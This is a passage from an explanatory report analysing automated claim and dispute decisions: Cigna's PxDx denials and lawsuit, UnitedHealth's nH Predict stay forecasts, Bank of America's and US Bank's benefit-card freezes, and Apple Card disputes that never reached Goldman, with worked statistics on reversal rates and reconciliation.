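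Neither ProPublica's figures nor Cigna's reply includes the number of proposed denials that doctors reversed, which would help show how much the doctors contributed. An audit that added claims with known errors to the batches would test this more directly.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica before publication that the reporting was "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that saying its doctors could reject claims without examining them was "incorrect". It declined to elaborate and did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

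Cigna responded more fully in a July press release (Cigna, 2023) and in a longer statement of eight points, several of which concern the effect on patients. PxDx applies only after treatment, when the doctor sends the bill, so Cigna says that it denies nobody care. Cigna uses it for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D screening, but not for most ultrasounds. For vitamin D screening, Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes, and it cites research by the American Board of Internal Medicine that the test doesn't improve treatment for other patients. A doctor whose claim is denied can resubmit it with an updated code or appeal. Cigna adds that most patients pay nothing extra, because a provider in its network should not bill them for a refused service. In its 2014 presentation on the nerve test, however, Cigna acknowledged a "potential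 for increased out of pocket costs".

Cigna also says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Both figures are consistent with ProPublica's. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, the software would have handled about five million claims in those two months. Automatic payment helps patients whose codes match, but the payment rate does not show how doctors handled the other claims.

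Cigna says that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match and are available to discuss them with the treating doctor. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, published by Becker's, adds that, according to Cigna, a physician reviews these claims individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 would take one minute. Cigna compares itself favourably with the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, which it says refuses such claims administratively and offers no conversation between doctors. According to ProPublica, however, Medicare's system stops payment of wrongly coded claims but does not reject them on medical grounds.

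Cigna says PxDx is simple sorting software that involves no algorithm, artificial intelligence or machine learning. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. A program that compares codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, though a very basic one that does not learn from data. The distinction makes little difference to the patient, since a fixed rule can be as final as a trained model if nobody checks its decisions.

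Cigna says that savings go to clients such as employers, not to its own profits, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Muney estimated that the formula had saved billions of dollars and, according to ProPublica, was certain that it had improved Cigna's profits. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which six patients filed against Cigna, alleges that in five of their plans Cigna both decided the claims and paid them. If so, Cigna would have kept at least some of the savings in those plans.

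### The judge and the button

The first important decision in the patients' case was the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that a judge at this stage considers whether the plaintiffs have described a plausible legal wrong, not whether it happened. Judge Dale Drozd therefore assumed that the complaint's account of PxDx was true, including the 1.2-second figure, which the plaintiffs had taken from ProPublica.

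According to the plaintiffs, Cigna's policies promise that a medical director will determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Drozd held that Cigna could not reasonably read the promise as covering a process in which an algorithm decides and a doctor merely "pushes the button". He reached this conclusion even assuming that Cigna had discretion to interpret the plan, the legal standard most favourable to it. A former official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that colleagues had suspected a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

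The patients brought three legal claims, and Drozd dismissed part of the case.

| Legal claim | Result in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cigna wrongly denied benefits | Dismissed for all six plaintiffs, who had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment |
| Cigna breached its duty to plan members by letting PxDx decide | Continued for three plaintiffs; dismissed for the three whose claims had not gone through PxDx |
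| Cigna broke California's unfair competition law | Continued for two plaintiffs; dismissed for the same three, and for one more who sued too late |

Drozd allowed the plaintiffs to amend the parts he dismissed. He did not decide whether Cigna owed any of them money for a test. The remaining claims are about how Cigna makes its decisions, and one possible remedy is a court order to change its procedure.

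The dismissal of three plaintiffs shows how hard it can be for a customer to prove that software was involved. One of Cigna's medical officers declared that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that no such letters existed for the three. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx but offered no evidence, so Judge Drozd accepted Cigna's account. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first named plaintiff, whose rejected claim was for an ultrasound.

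The records conflict on Randall Rentsch, who sued too late on one surviving claim. He said he learned of PxDx from ProPublica's article in 2023, but the complaint also described a 2016 letter that mentioned PxDx. Drozd relied on that letter in finding that Rentsch could have known earlier. In its later answer, Cigna denied sending a letter on that date about the treatment in question. A reliable audit trail would let both sides establish which claims the software processed and what the patients were told.

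Lawyers for both sides described where the case stands in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August. The named plaintiffs are now Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses are giving evidence jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The lawyers proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients, with further written arguments until March 2027. The trial is currently scheduled for November 2027.

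### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Under California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request because the care is not medically necessary. Cigna again argued that its medical directors met this requirement. Drozd answered that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

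Drozd also had to decide whether the Californian rule applied at all, because a federal law on employee benefits, ERISA, overrides most state laws that affect employers' health plans but makes an exception for laws that regulate insurance. He found that the rule fell within the exception, since an insurer in California can no longer offer a lower premium in exchange for leaving medical decisions to somebody or something other than a clinician. The exception generally doesn't help the many workers whose employer pays their medical bills from its own funds and hires an insurer only to administer the plan.

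Maryland's law requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate a case. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply. A California statute in force since January 2025 goes further and specifically forbids insurers to let artificial intelligence or other software tools deny care on grounds of medical necessity. These rules specify who must decide, but they set no minimum time for a review, and a signature can satisfy them on paper unless a regulator or a court asks what the doctor did. European courts and regulators face a similar problem when they assess whether a person's involvement in a decision is meaningful.

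### nH Predict and the length of a stay

UnitedHealth's software, nH Predict, instead forecasts how long a patient's care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility should last after a hospital stay. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, developed it. A patient may need weeks of such care after a fall or a stroke. Many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits through a private insurer, under an arrangement called Medicare Advantage, and the insurer decides how long to keep paying for the care.

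*The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026), a physician's commentary on the resulting lawsuit, repeats the best public description of the tool. A case manager enters facts such as the patient's age, living situation and physical abilities. The program looks for similar patients in a database of six million and estimates what care the new patient will need, how long she will stay and when she can leave. There are no public statistics on its accuracy, and UnitedHealth has refused patients' and doctors' requests to see its output.

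The forecast is an estimate, and it becomes a denial only when somebody stops payment because of it. Suppose that half of similar patients went home within 20 days. The rest stayed longer, some because they healed slowly and some perhaps because the facility profited from keeping them. On day 21, the forecast cannot show which of these reasons explains why a patient is still there. A clinician who examines the patient or reads her notes may be able to tell, so the human reviewer's task is much more substantial than checking whether two codes match.

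The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth prevented staff from doing that task properly. They include the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who was recovering from a fractured leg and ankle, and a 74-year-old patient who had had a stroke. They allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying for care based on the forecast, against the advice of the patients' doctors, so patients left too early or paid thousands of dollars themselves. They also allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, and disciplined or fired employees who deviated from it.

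A target like that would leave almost no room for an override. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to a case manager's average and not to each patient, a case manager with 50 patients, each forecast to stay 20 days, would have a total margin of ten days. If one patient needed two more weeks, the case manager could stay on target only by sending others home early.

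UnitedHealth's records of review times could look much better than Cigna's, because a case manager might spend an hour on a file, know the patient well and still choose the forecast date. The target would also make the software appear more accurate than it is. If staff end payment on the forecast date and patients leave because they cannot afford to stay, actual stays will come to resemble the forecasts.

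UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It has described the tool as a guide that helps it tell families and care providers what a patient may need. It says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

Those criteria matter because Medicare requires an individual decision. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but may not end payment based on the prediction alone. Dinerstein considers the requirement of individual review the weakest point in UnitedHealth's defence. He notes that the plaintiffs shifted the emphasis of their complaint from the algorithm to the lack of human oversight when they amended it.

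### What the Minnesota court has decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim, of the federal court in Minnesota, dismissed most of the plaintiffs' legal claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that the law reads into a contract. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its own written promises about who would make coverage decisions, which the court can determine without ruling on what Medicare should have covered. Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from completing every stage of Medicare's appeals process before suing. Like Drozd, he ruled only on whether the case could continue and did not decide whether the allegations were true.

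Since then the two sides have mostly argued about evidence. In February 2026 UnitedHealth opposed a motion to make it produce more documents, and the court issued a discovery order in March. Later that month the plaintiffs asked for the bids UnitedHealth had submitted to the Medicare agency since 2017, which contain the calculations behind its premiums. UnitedHealth largely objected.

The plaintiffs want the bids because of how they propose to measure their loss. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August, members paid too much for insurance that promised a proper review of claims and didn't provide one. A week earlier, UnitedHealth had asked permission to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to award damages that would in effect alter a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs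 replied that UnitedHealth had missed the deadline by more than a year and had known about their theory since 2023. This dispute could determine whether UnitedHealth has to pay damages to a large group of members, but it has little bearing on whether staff followed the forecast.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not an error rate

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case say that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, either by the company or by a federal administrative judge. This is the most widely repeated number in the case, and news reports and critics have often turned it into a claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. Dinerstein warns that a reversal rate is different from an error rate, though a footnote to his own article treats them as the same.

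The difference arises because very few people appeal. According to the complaint in the Cigna case, policyholders appeal roughly 0.2% of denied claims. PBS News Hour gives the same rate, from federal data on more than 49 million denials in 2021. The complaint's source covers plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces, so the figure doesn't describe Cigna's employer plans or UnitedHealth's Medicare members. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to a document ProPublica saw. The 0.2% figure still illustrates how little a reversal rate can reveal.

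People appeal about two of every 1,000 denials. With a reversal rate of 90%, an average of 1.8 are reversed. Nobody has checked the other 998, so the error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2%, if all of those were correct, to almost 100%, if all were wrong. If people appealed 5% of denials, as Cigna estimates, they would win 45 of 50 appeals. That would still leave 950 denials unexamined and an error rate anywhere between 4.5% and 99.5%.

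In symbols, let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed and *u* the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. If every appeal ends with the right answer, the error rate is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

When *a* is close to zero, the error rate depends almost entirely on *u*, which can't be measured from appeals. The error rate equals the reversal rate only if *u* equals *r*, meaning that people who appeal are no more likely to have a good case than those who don't. That is unlikely, because someone whose doctor will write a letter, or whose denial contradicts the insurer's own published policy, has more reason to appeal than someone who suspects the insurer is right.

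The 90% figure can still be used to calculate how much more often wrongly denied patients would have to appeal than rightly denied ones for nine in ten appeals to succeed.

| Wrong denials per 1,000 | How often wrongly denied patients appeal, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| 900 | Equally often |
| 500 | 9 times as often |
| 130 | 60 times as often |
| 100 | 81 times as often |

The error rate across all denials can therefore be low only if the denials people appeal are much more likely to be wrong than the rest. That may be the case, since appeals take effort and people tend to appeal when they have a good case, but a reversal rate of 90% still gives a regulator good reason to investigate. Illness can also keep frail patients with excellent cases from appealing, so the uncontested denials may include some of the worst mistakes.

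Some appeals end in the wrong decision, which the table doesn't account for. Cigna's own doctor upheld van Terheyden's denial before an outsider reversed it. An insurer may also reverse a denial because fighting a small claim costs more than paying it, or because the patient's doctor has sent records that were missing the first time. If records were missing, the original denial may have been reasonable on the information available, even though the patient was entitled to the care all along.

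Reviewing a sample of all denials, appealed or not, gives a better estimate. The inspector general of the US health department did this for Medicare Advantage insurers and found that 13% of refused requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules. Of refused payments, 18% met both the coverage and the billing rules. These error rates are serious for people who need care, but far below 90%. They cover many insurers and many ways of deciding, so they do not measure the accuracy of nH Predict.

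### What happened to patients' care

Dinerstein summarises one peer-reviewed study of insurers' use of nH Predict. It found that the algorithm reduced coverage of post-hospital care by 13%. Patients were about as likely as before to enter a nursing facility, but the share who stayed more than 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56%. This implies a drop from nearly 13% to between 5% and 6%. Stays fell most in for-profit facilities, which have a stronger incentive to keep patients longer than necessary. Deaths and hospital readmissions did not increase, and the study's author concluded that an algorithm used in this way can reduce relatively low-value care.

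These results suggest that some of the long stays did little for patients' health, at least as measured by survival and return to hospital, so patients may not have needed every day of care that was cut. The results also make it more plausible that the forecasts affected decisions, because long stays would be unlikely to fall by half if staff consulted the tool only for background. The study doesn't show whether targets or discipline played any part.

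Deaths and readmissions don't fully measure recovery from a stroke or a broken leg. A patient may go home unable to climb the stairs or wash without help and never return to hospital. An average can also hide harm to patients who lost treatment they needed, if others benefited from leaving an institution sooner. The plaintiffs' complaint is also partly about money. A patient who paid for her last two weeks of rehabilitation and recovered well would count as a good outcome in the study, even if UnitedHealth should have paid.

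## Bank of America: a fraud filter in place of investigators

In September 2020 Bank of America began using an automated filter to reject theft claims from people on unemployment benefit. No employee examined a flagged claim before the bank denied it and froze the customer's account, whereas at Cigna a doctor still signed each refusal, however briefly. The main source is the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer finance law. Bank of America accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, and no court has tested them.

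### How the filter replaced the investigation

Twelve states had contracts with Bank of America to pay benefits through prepaid debit cards. Each state decided who qualified and sent the money, and the bank issued the cards and dealt with any problems. Eligible Californians could ask the state for cheques by post instead, but they could not choose a card from another bank.

A cardholder who found a withdrawal she hadn't made could file a "notice of error". Under federal law, the bank then had ten business days to investigate, reach a decision and report it. It could take up to 45 calendar days, or up to 90 in some cases, if it provisionally credited the money first. It could not reject the claim without a good-faith investigation and a reasonable basis, and it had to review at least its own records.

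Until late September 2020, the bank's investigations of disputed withdrawals could include comparing the location of the withdrawal with where the customer lived or usually spent money, checking camera footage if the withdrawal was from one of the bank's own cash machines, and contacting the customer. These checks can help distinguish a victim of theft from someone who withdrew the money and then denied it.

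On 28 September the bank started running these claims through a filter with three indicators. If a claim met any one of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred, skipped the earlier checks and froze the account. The CFPB doesn't name the indicators but calls them "a simple set of flags" in its press release, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. A customer with a frozen account could not spend the benefits already in it or receive new payments into it. Reporting a theft of a few hundred dollars could therefore cut a customer off from her whole income.

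Bank of America had automated the complaint stage, which many organisations leave to staff. Automation bias explains little here, because no one reviewed the filter's decisions. Managers had decided in advance that those decisions would be final, and according to the CFPB, they knew or should have known that some would be wrong. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that finding fraud would require "a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable".

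From 4 October to 2 December the bank rejected flagged claims but, by mistake, did not freeze the accounts. After discovering this, it froze them on or about 17 December, up to ten weeks after some customers had received their denials. It did not freeze the accounts of customers whose denials it had already reversed or who were waiting for an answer to a request for reconsideration. The bank could have used the two months of open accounts to see how many flagged customers went on to behave like thieves, but the CFPB does not report that it checked.

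### What the 188,000 figure counts

Between 28 September 2020 and 8 June 2021, the filter wrongly rejected about 188,000 notices of error from people nationwide who qualified for benefits, according to the CFPB. The bank did not look at any other information relevant to their claims. Even the hasty reviewer in the earlier example of 10,000 payments would have accepted some of these notices.

The 188,000 figure counts only mistakes. The CFPB doesn't report how many false claims the filter correctly rejected, so the share of its denials that were wrong is unknown. That share would be half if the filter correctly rejected another 188,000 claims, and about a tenth if it correctly rejected 1.7 million. The CFPB also doesn't explain how it arrived at 188,000, and it left the bank to propose a method for identifying the people affected.

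Soon after the launch, the bank also ran the filter over older Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid. The filter found no error in more than 11,000 of them, and the bank took the money back. The software overrode earlier investigations that could have drawn on camera footage or a conversation with the customer. Some of the 11,000 may have been false claims that staff had paid during a hectic summer, but the CFPB doesn't say how many. It called the reversals abusive because the bank had told customers that their claims were settled, and customers could do nothing to protect themselves. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected a reversal only if the customer asked it to reconsider.

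### Trying to undo a freeze

Suppose the filter rejected a Californian woman's claim on 1 October 2020. The obstacles in this hypothetical case come from the CFPB's findings.

The customer receives a letter saying that her claim or account has been the subject of fraudulent or suspicious activity. It doesn't mention that the bank has frozen the account, so she may find out only when her card stops working. The handoff fails because this context is lost, and she can't contest a freeze she doesn't know about. In December the bank began sending a separate letter about freezes, but it arrived several days into the freeze, and some customers never received one.

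Cardholders who rang the bank about frozen accounts spent hours a day on the phone, and some calls were cut off or transferred. The CFPB's best figures on waiting times come from the division that took new theft reports, where callers waited nearly two hours on average in May and June 2020 and more than an hour between September and December. Staff didn't have enough time for the number of cases. Until the end of September, the division had fewer than 300 agents for the whole country. It closed at night and on Sundays, although the bank promised on its website that help was available at any hour.

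Callers also had to speak first to an agent in the main call centre, who had no authority to accept a theft report and could only transfer them. Customers could not file a report online or at a branch either. When an agent finally answered the woman's questions about her frozen account, he wrongly told her that the state had ordered the freeze. Context was lost again, and the false explanation also directed her complaint to the state, which had not made the decision.

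Even a well-informed agent could have done little for her, because the bank generally required customers to prove their identity again through California's Employment Development Department before it would lift a freeze. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff and received an average of 6.7 million calls a week. If all of them had answered phones for 40 hours a week, they would have had 30 seconds for each call. In August the department answered and resolved 1% of incoming calls. At that rate, if each call had an independent chance of success, the woman would have had to ring 69 times for an even chance of getting her problem resolved. The rate may have improved by October, but the bank had met with the department dozens of times that summer and had good reason to think it could not cope with the customers being sent there.

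Despite those meetings, the bank did not tell the department about the filter or the freezes before it introduced them. The handoff failed because the bank treated the next step as the state's job but did not pass the case on. The department also could not easily correct the original mistake, because confirming the woman's identity would not show whether a thief had made the disputed withdrawal. To get the stolen money back, she would still have to ask the bank to reconsider her claim.

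Until 18 March 2021 the bank made an exception to the referral only for customers whose complaints of particular hardship reached its executives through a state or congressional representative, a legal aid group, a private lawyer or the media. The bank could therefore help customers without the state when it chose to, but it did not give that authority to the people answering the phones. The route favoured customers who knew whom to ask, so executives may have got a misleading impression of the problem.

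Many customers went weeks without their benefits, and some went months. Some paid late fees and interest on other accounts or missed phone and utility bills. Others faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car. From 18 March 2021 the bank blocked flagged cards instead of freezing accounts, and customers could remove the block by verifying their identity directly with the bank. The filter kept rejecting claims without further investigation for almost three more months.

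### Was the work unmanageable?

US unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020, and millions of people needed benefits. The bank had a serious problem with two kinds of fraud, both of which the CFPB acknowledges in its press release. Thieves stole from the cards of people entitled to benefits. Other criminals obtained benefits in false names and then reported their own spending as theft, hoping to be paid twice. Paying every claim would have rewarded the second kind of fraud, and some of the freezes presumably did stop criminals.

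Bank of America responded to the penalties by saying that the states were responsible for reviewing and approving applications. According to The Wealth Advisor, it also said that the government had acknowledged "unprecedented criminal activity" in the expanded programme. The bank had not chosen who received the cards, but it alone had the duty to investigate disputed transactions, and the CFPB's findings concern how it did that.

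A rough calculation helps to judge whether "unmanageable" was accurate. If an investigation took an hour on average, checking the 188,000 wrongly rejected claims over the 36 weeks the filter operated would have occupied about 130 people full-time. Staff would also have had to investigate false claims, because they could not have known in advance which claims were honest. If there had been as many false claims as honest ones, the work would have needed about 260 people, or nearly 800 at three hours a claim. These figures rest on assumptions, and the true number of claims may have been much larger. Finding and training hundreds of investigators within weeks in a pandemic would have been hard, even for a bank with assets of about $2.5 trillion, but doing so over eight months looks more feasible.

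The shortage of investigators also excuses some of the bank's choices better than others. With more fraud, a larger share of the filter's flags would have been right, and it would have been sensible to use the filter to decide which claims to examine first. But the surge in fraud doesn't explain why the bank failed to tell customers about a freeze or warn the state department, and it doesn't justify reopening thousands of claims that staff had already investigated. Rohit Chopra, then director of the CFPB, said in the press release that when the bank "got overwhelmed, instead of stepping up, it stepped back".

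### Penalties and redress

The CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million in July 2022. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million on the same day. Besides the filter, the OCC's own investigation covered how the bank managed risk and controlled the programme, and found weaknesses in both. The OCC also ordered changes to how the whole bank handles complaints (OCC, 2022).

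The bank had to pay customers the value of the disputed transactions it had wrongly refused to reimburse, plus a lump sum for the harm caused by losing access to their accounts. Customers who had lost more could submit evidence to an independent administrator. The CFPB estimated the total at hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank could not require customers to give up their right to sue in return for payment.

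The CFPB prohibited the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing an account for unemployment benefit cards solely because of an automated fraud filter. The order also requires the bank to consider all information relevant to the claim, including its own records, so a nominal review would not satisfy it. By contrast, the laws in the Cigna case mostly specify who must decide rather than what they must consider.

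To give customers a way to regain access, the order also required Bank of America to let Californian customers verify their identity with the bank itself, including at a branch, unless the state had asked for the check or the freeze, the state had disqualified the person, or the law required otherwise. The bank also had to assess the risks of another rise in customer numbers.

### Which orders remain in force

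Only one of the two orders against Bank of America appears to be in force. Hill (2026), in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, reported on 18 June that the OCC had ended its order. The bank may not have done everything the OCC asked, because the agency ends an order when a bank has complied with all of it, but also when the unmet parts have become outdated or irrelevant, or when it has moved them into a new order (OCC, 2026).

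The ban on filter-only decisions is in the CFPB's order, so the OCC's step did not lift it. The CFPB's order lasts at least five years, until July 2027, unless the agency ends it early. Its case page, *Bank of America, N.A*, showed no early termination in late June 2026. When the CFPB ended a different Bank of America order early, over mortgage data, it announced this on that order's page, so the lack of an announcement is reasonable evidence that the 2022 order still applies. The ban covers only unemployment benefit cards, but the bank still has a general legal duty to investigate disputed electronic payments on other accounts.

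### US Bank's freezes

US Bank ran a similar card programme for at least 19 states and the District of Columbia, and also introduced new criteria for freezing accounts in the summer of 2020. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) covers what followed, and US Bank, like Bank of America, accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

| | Bank of America | US Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a freeze | A theft report that met one of three indicators | Suspected fraud under expanded criteria |
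| Route back | The state agency in California, until March 2021 | The bank itself, by fax, website or phone app |
| Scale | About 188,000 wrongly denied claims | Tens of thousands of eligible people with frozen accounts |
| Time without access | Weeks, in some cases months | On average a month or longer for freezes from August to November 2020, and several weeks for later ones |
| CFPB penalty | $100 million | $15 million |
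| Redress | An estimated hundreds of millions of dollars | $5.7 million set aside |

Unlike California's department and Bank of America's telephone agents, US Bank could both check a customer's identity and unfreeze the account itself, but its process still failed. In August 2020 it told agents to ask customers to fax an identity card, a Social Security card and a tax document. Staff were slow to review the faxes, rejected some as illegible and gave incomplete or wrong advice on how to correct them, so customers often had to send everything again.

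In late September US Bank introduced a phone app that let customers submit a photo of themselves and their identity card. At first the bank told agents to offer the app only for certain kinds of freeze. It changed the instructions in late October, but agents kept telling many customers to use a fax machine until at least mid-November. Half of the app submissions failed, according to US Bank's data from 7 December, and resubmissions and further reviews then created backlogs.

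Some customers who did get through had to start again, because until January 2021 US Bank continued to freeze the accounts of people who had already proved who they were. Apparently, passing a check did not stop the fraud controls from flagging the customer again. Context can also be lost when staff hand a case back to software.

The CFPB found that US Bank had acted unfairly by giving eligible people no adequate way to regain their money in time, but it did not find the bank's freezing criteria themselves unlawful. (It also found that in more than 5,860 of about 135,000 theft reports, the bank had investigated too slowly without crediting the customer on time.) The order therefore let US Bank keep freezing accounts automatically but required it to have adequate means to process the documents it demanded, and to keep testing its identity checks. This protects customers less than the ban imposed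 on Bank of America, because an honest customer may still lose access first and have to prove her case later. It may be more realistic for a bank that must stop a thief within minutes, provided that customers can regain access quickly.

The CFPB ended US Bank's order on 18 September 2025, according to Orrick (2025), more than three years before it was due to expire. In its *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025), the agency noted that US Bank had paid its penalty, made the redress payments and taken steps to prevent future violations. It also waived any alleged failure to comply. The termination ended US Bank's duty under the order to keep testing the identity checks.

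### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

There is little sign of new federal cases about automated account freezes. *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026) reports that by 13 July 2026 the agency had started only one case under its current leadership, against the failed financial technology company Synapse, and had cancelled or changed at least 23 settled orders. The report is by Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, consumer groups critical of that leadership. In April 2025 the CFPB also dropped a lawsuit that accused Comerica Bank of hanging up on people who received Social Security payments. The CFPB says it closed about 40% of its pending investigations in 2025 to match its new priorities.

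Bank of America received a much larger penalty in October 2026, for the opposite kind of error. Three federal authorities imposed penalties of more than $1.21 billion on it for violating money-laundering and sanctions laws, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026). One was the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The bank admitted the facts in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which it had not done in 2022.

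This case concerned software that flags suspicious transactions for investigators. According to Legal 500, the bank adjusted the software in 2021 with the aim of "case load reduction" and accepted that the software would miss some reportable activity. When the bank eventually made the monitoring more sensitive, it expected to have twice as many investigations and to need roughly 750 more staff. The bank had fitted both this software and the benefit-card filter to the number of investigators it had, although the software produced errors of omission and the filter errors of commission.

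## Apple Card: disputes lost between two companies

Tens of thousands of disputes over Apple Card charges never reached Goldman Sachs, the bank responsible for investigating them. The CFPB explained how this happened in an order against Apple dated 23 October 2024. A second CFPB order, issued against Goldman the same day, covers the disputes that did arrive. Both companies accepted their orders without admitting or denying the findings.

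### The path of a dispute

Apple and Goldman agreed in December 2017 to offer a credit card together. Apple designed the screens customers used to manage the card, while Goldman lent the money and investigated disputes. The card launched on 20 August 2019.

Suppose a customer finds a $200 charge from a shop she has never visited. She opens Wallet, the iPhone app that holds her card, selects the charge and taps "Report an Issue". She chooses a type of problem and taps "Done", and the phone opens Messages with a message already written, which she sends. Apple's system should then connect her to Goldman, which should investigate.

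She might already have given legal notice of a billing error. US rules require the notice to be in writing, to arrive within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and to identify the customer and the account. It must also give the amount, the date and her reasons, as far as she can provide them. Goldman's customer agreement and monthly statements told cardholders that they could use Messages, so the CFPB concluded that a message sent this way could count as legal notice until at least 31 July 2021.

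After receiving a notice, the bank has 30 days to acknowledge it, unless it settles the matter sooner, and two billing cycles (at most 90 days) to investigate and send its decision. Until it sends that decision, it may not tell credit agencies that the customer has failed to pay the disputed sum.

### The second form

On 25 June 2020, Apple added a step that it had proposed and designed. For certain types of problem, a customer who sent the first message received a link to another form, under the words "Ok. We'll need a little more information about this transaction." If she didn't submit the form, Apple did not send her dispute to Goldman.

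A customer could easily miss the link or assume that her first message was enough. According to the CFPB, neither company adequately told customers that their dispute would go no further if they left the form unfinished, and neither followed up with them or investigated. Some customers waited a long time for a credit. Goldman also reported some of them to credit agencies over the disputed sums before anyone had reviewed their disputes.

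It was reasonable for Apple to ask for more information, since an investigator may need to know whether the customer still has her card or when she returned a faulty product. Apple's mistake was to make delivery of the dispute depend on her answer. It could have sent Goldman the first message at once and added the second form if it arrived. Goldman's staff could then have telephoned the customer about anything missing from the case.

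The CFPB says only that "tens of thousands" of notices went undelivered, up to at least 31 July 2021. Even 20,000 over those 13 months would be about 50 a day. 31 July is also the last date on which the CFPB found that monthly statements still invited customers to use Messages, so it may mark when the messages stopped counting as legal notices. The order doesn't say when Apple repaired the routing.

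According to the CFPB's press release, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Responds After Being Fined Alongside Goldman Sachs for 'Apple Card Failures'* (2024), the problem persisted even after Goldman had alerted Apple. The release gives no date for the alert, and neither order mentions one, which makes it harder to judge both companies. If Goldman alerted Apple in the summer of 2020, both knew for about a year that disputes were going missing. If it did so in July 2021, they may have been slow to discover the fault but quicker to repair it.

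Until Goldman noticed, its investigators were making errors of omission, but not through automation bias, since nothing about those customers had reached them.

### Why each company's records could look complete

Disputes can disappear without leaving a backlog when one company runs the app and a separate bank investigates. In a hypothetical month, customers send 10,000 first messages, and 4,000 of them are about problems that trigger a second form. If one in five of those customers doesn't complete the form, 800 disputes can be lost this way.

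| | No second form | Second form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First messages sent by customers | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Disputes passed on by the app company | 6,000 | 3,200 | 9,200 |
| Disputes received by the bank | 6,000 | 3,200 | 9,200 |
| Closed by the bank | 5,800 | 3,100 | 8,900 |
| Still open at the bank | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| **Sent by customers but never received by the bank** | **0** | **800** | **800** |

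The app company can truthfully report that it delivered all 9,200 completed disputes, and the bank that it has closed 8,900 of them and is working on the other 300. Neither has an overdue case in its queue. Someone would find the missing 800 only by subtracting the 9,200 disputes the bank received from the number of messages customers sent.

In practice, a few differences are legitimate. Let *S* be the disputes customers sent, *W* those they withdrew before delivery, *T* those still in transit and *R* the separate disputes that the bank received. The number missing is

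*S* − *W* − *T* − *R*.

The bank checks that *R* equals the number of disputes it has closed plus the number still open. In the example, this check balances despite the lost disputes because it starts after the point where they were lost.

The comparison works only if the app company counts a dispute as submitted when the customer presses send. If it waits until both forms are complete, *S* falls to 9,200 and the gap disappears. That definition might seem sensible to a software team that thinks of an unfinished form as abandoned, but it would hide every affected customer.

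Totals can also agree by accident. If a fault sends 800 of the delivered disputes twice, the bank logs 10,000 entries and the loss seems to be zero. The companies therefore need to match individual case numbers. They should also break down the results by type of problem and by day. The table shows no losses among disputes without a second form and 20% among those with one, which points to the second form as the cause. On the day the app company introduced the form, the gap would have risen from zero to about 27 disputes a day, so a daily comparison could have revealed the problem within a week.

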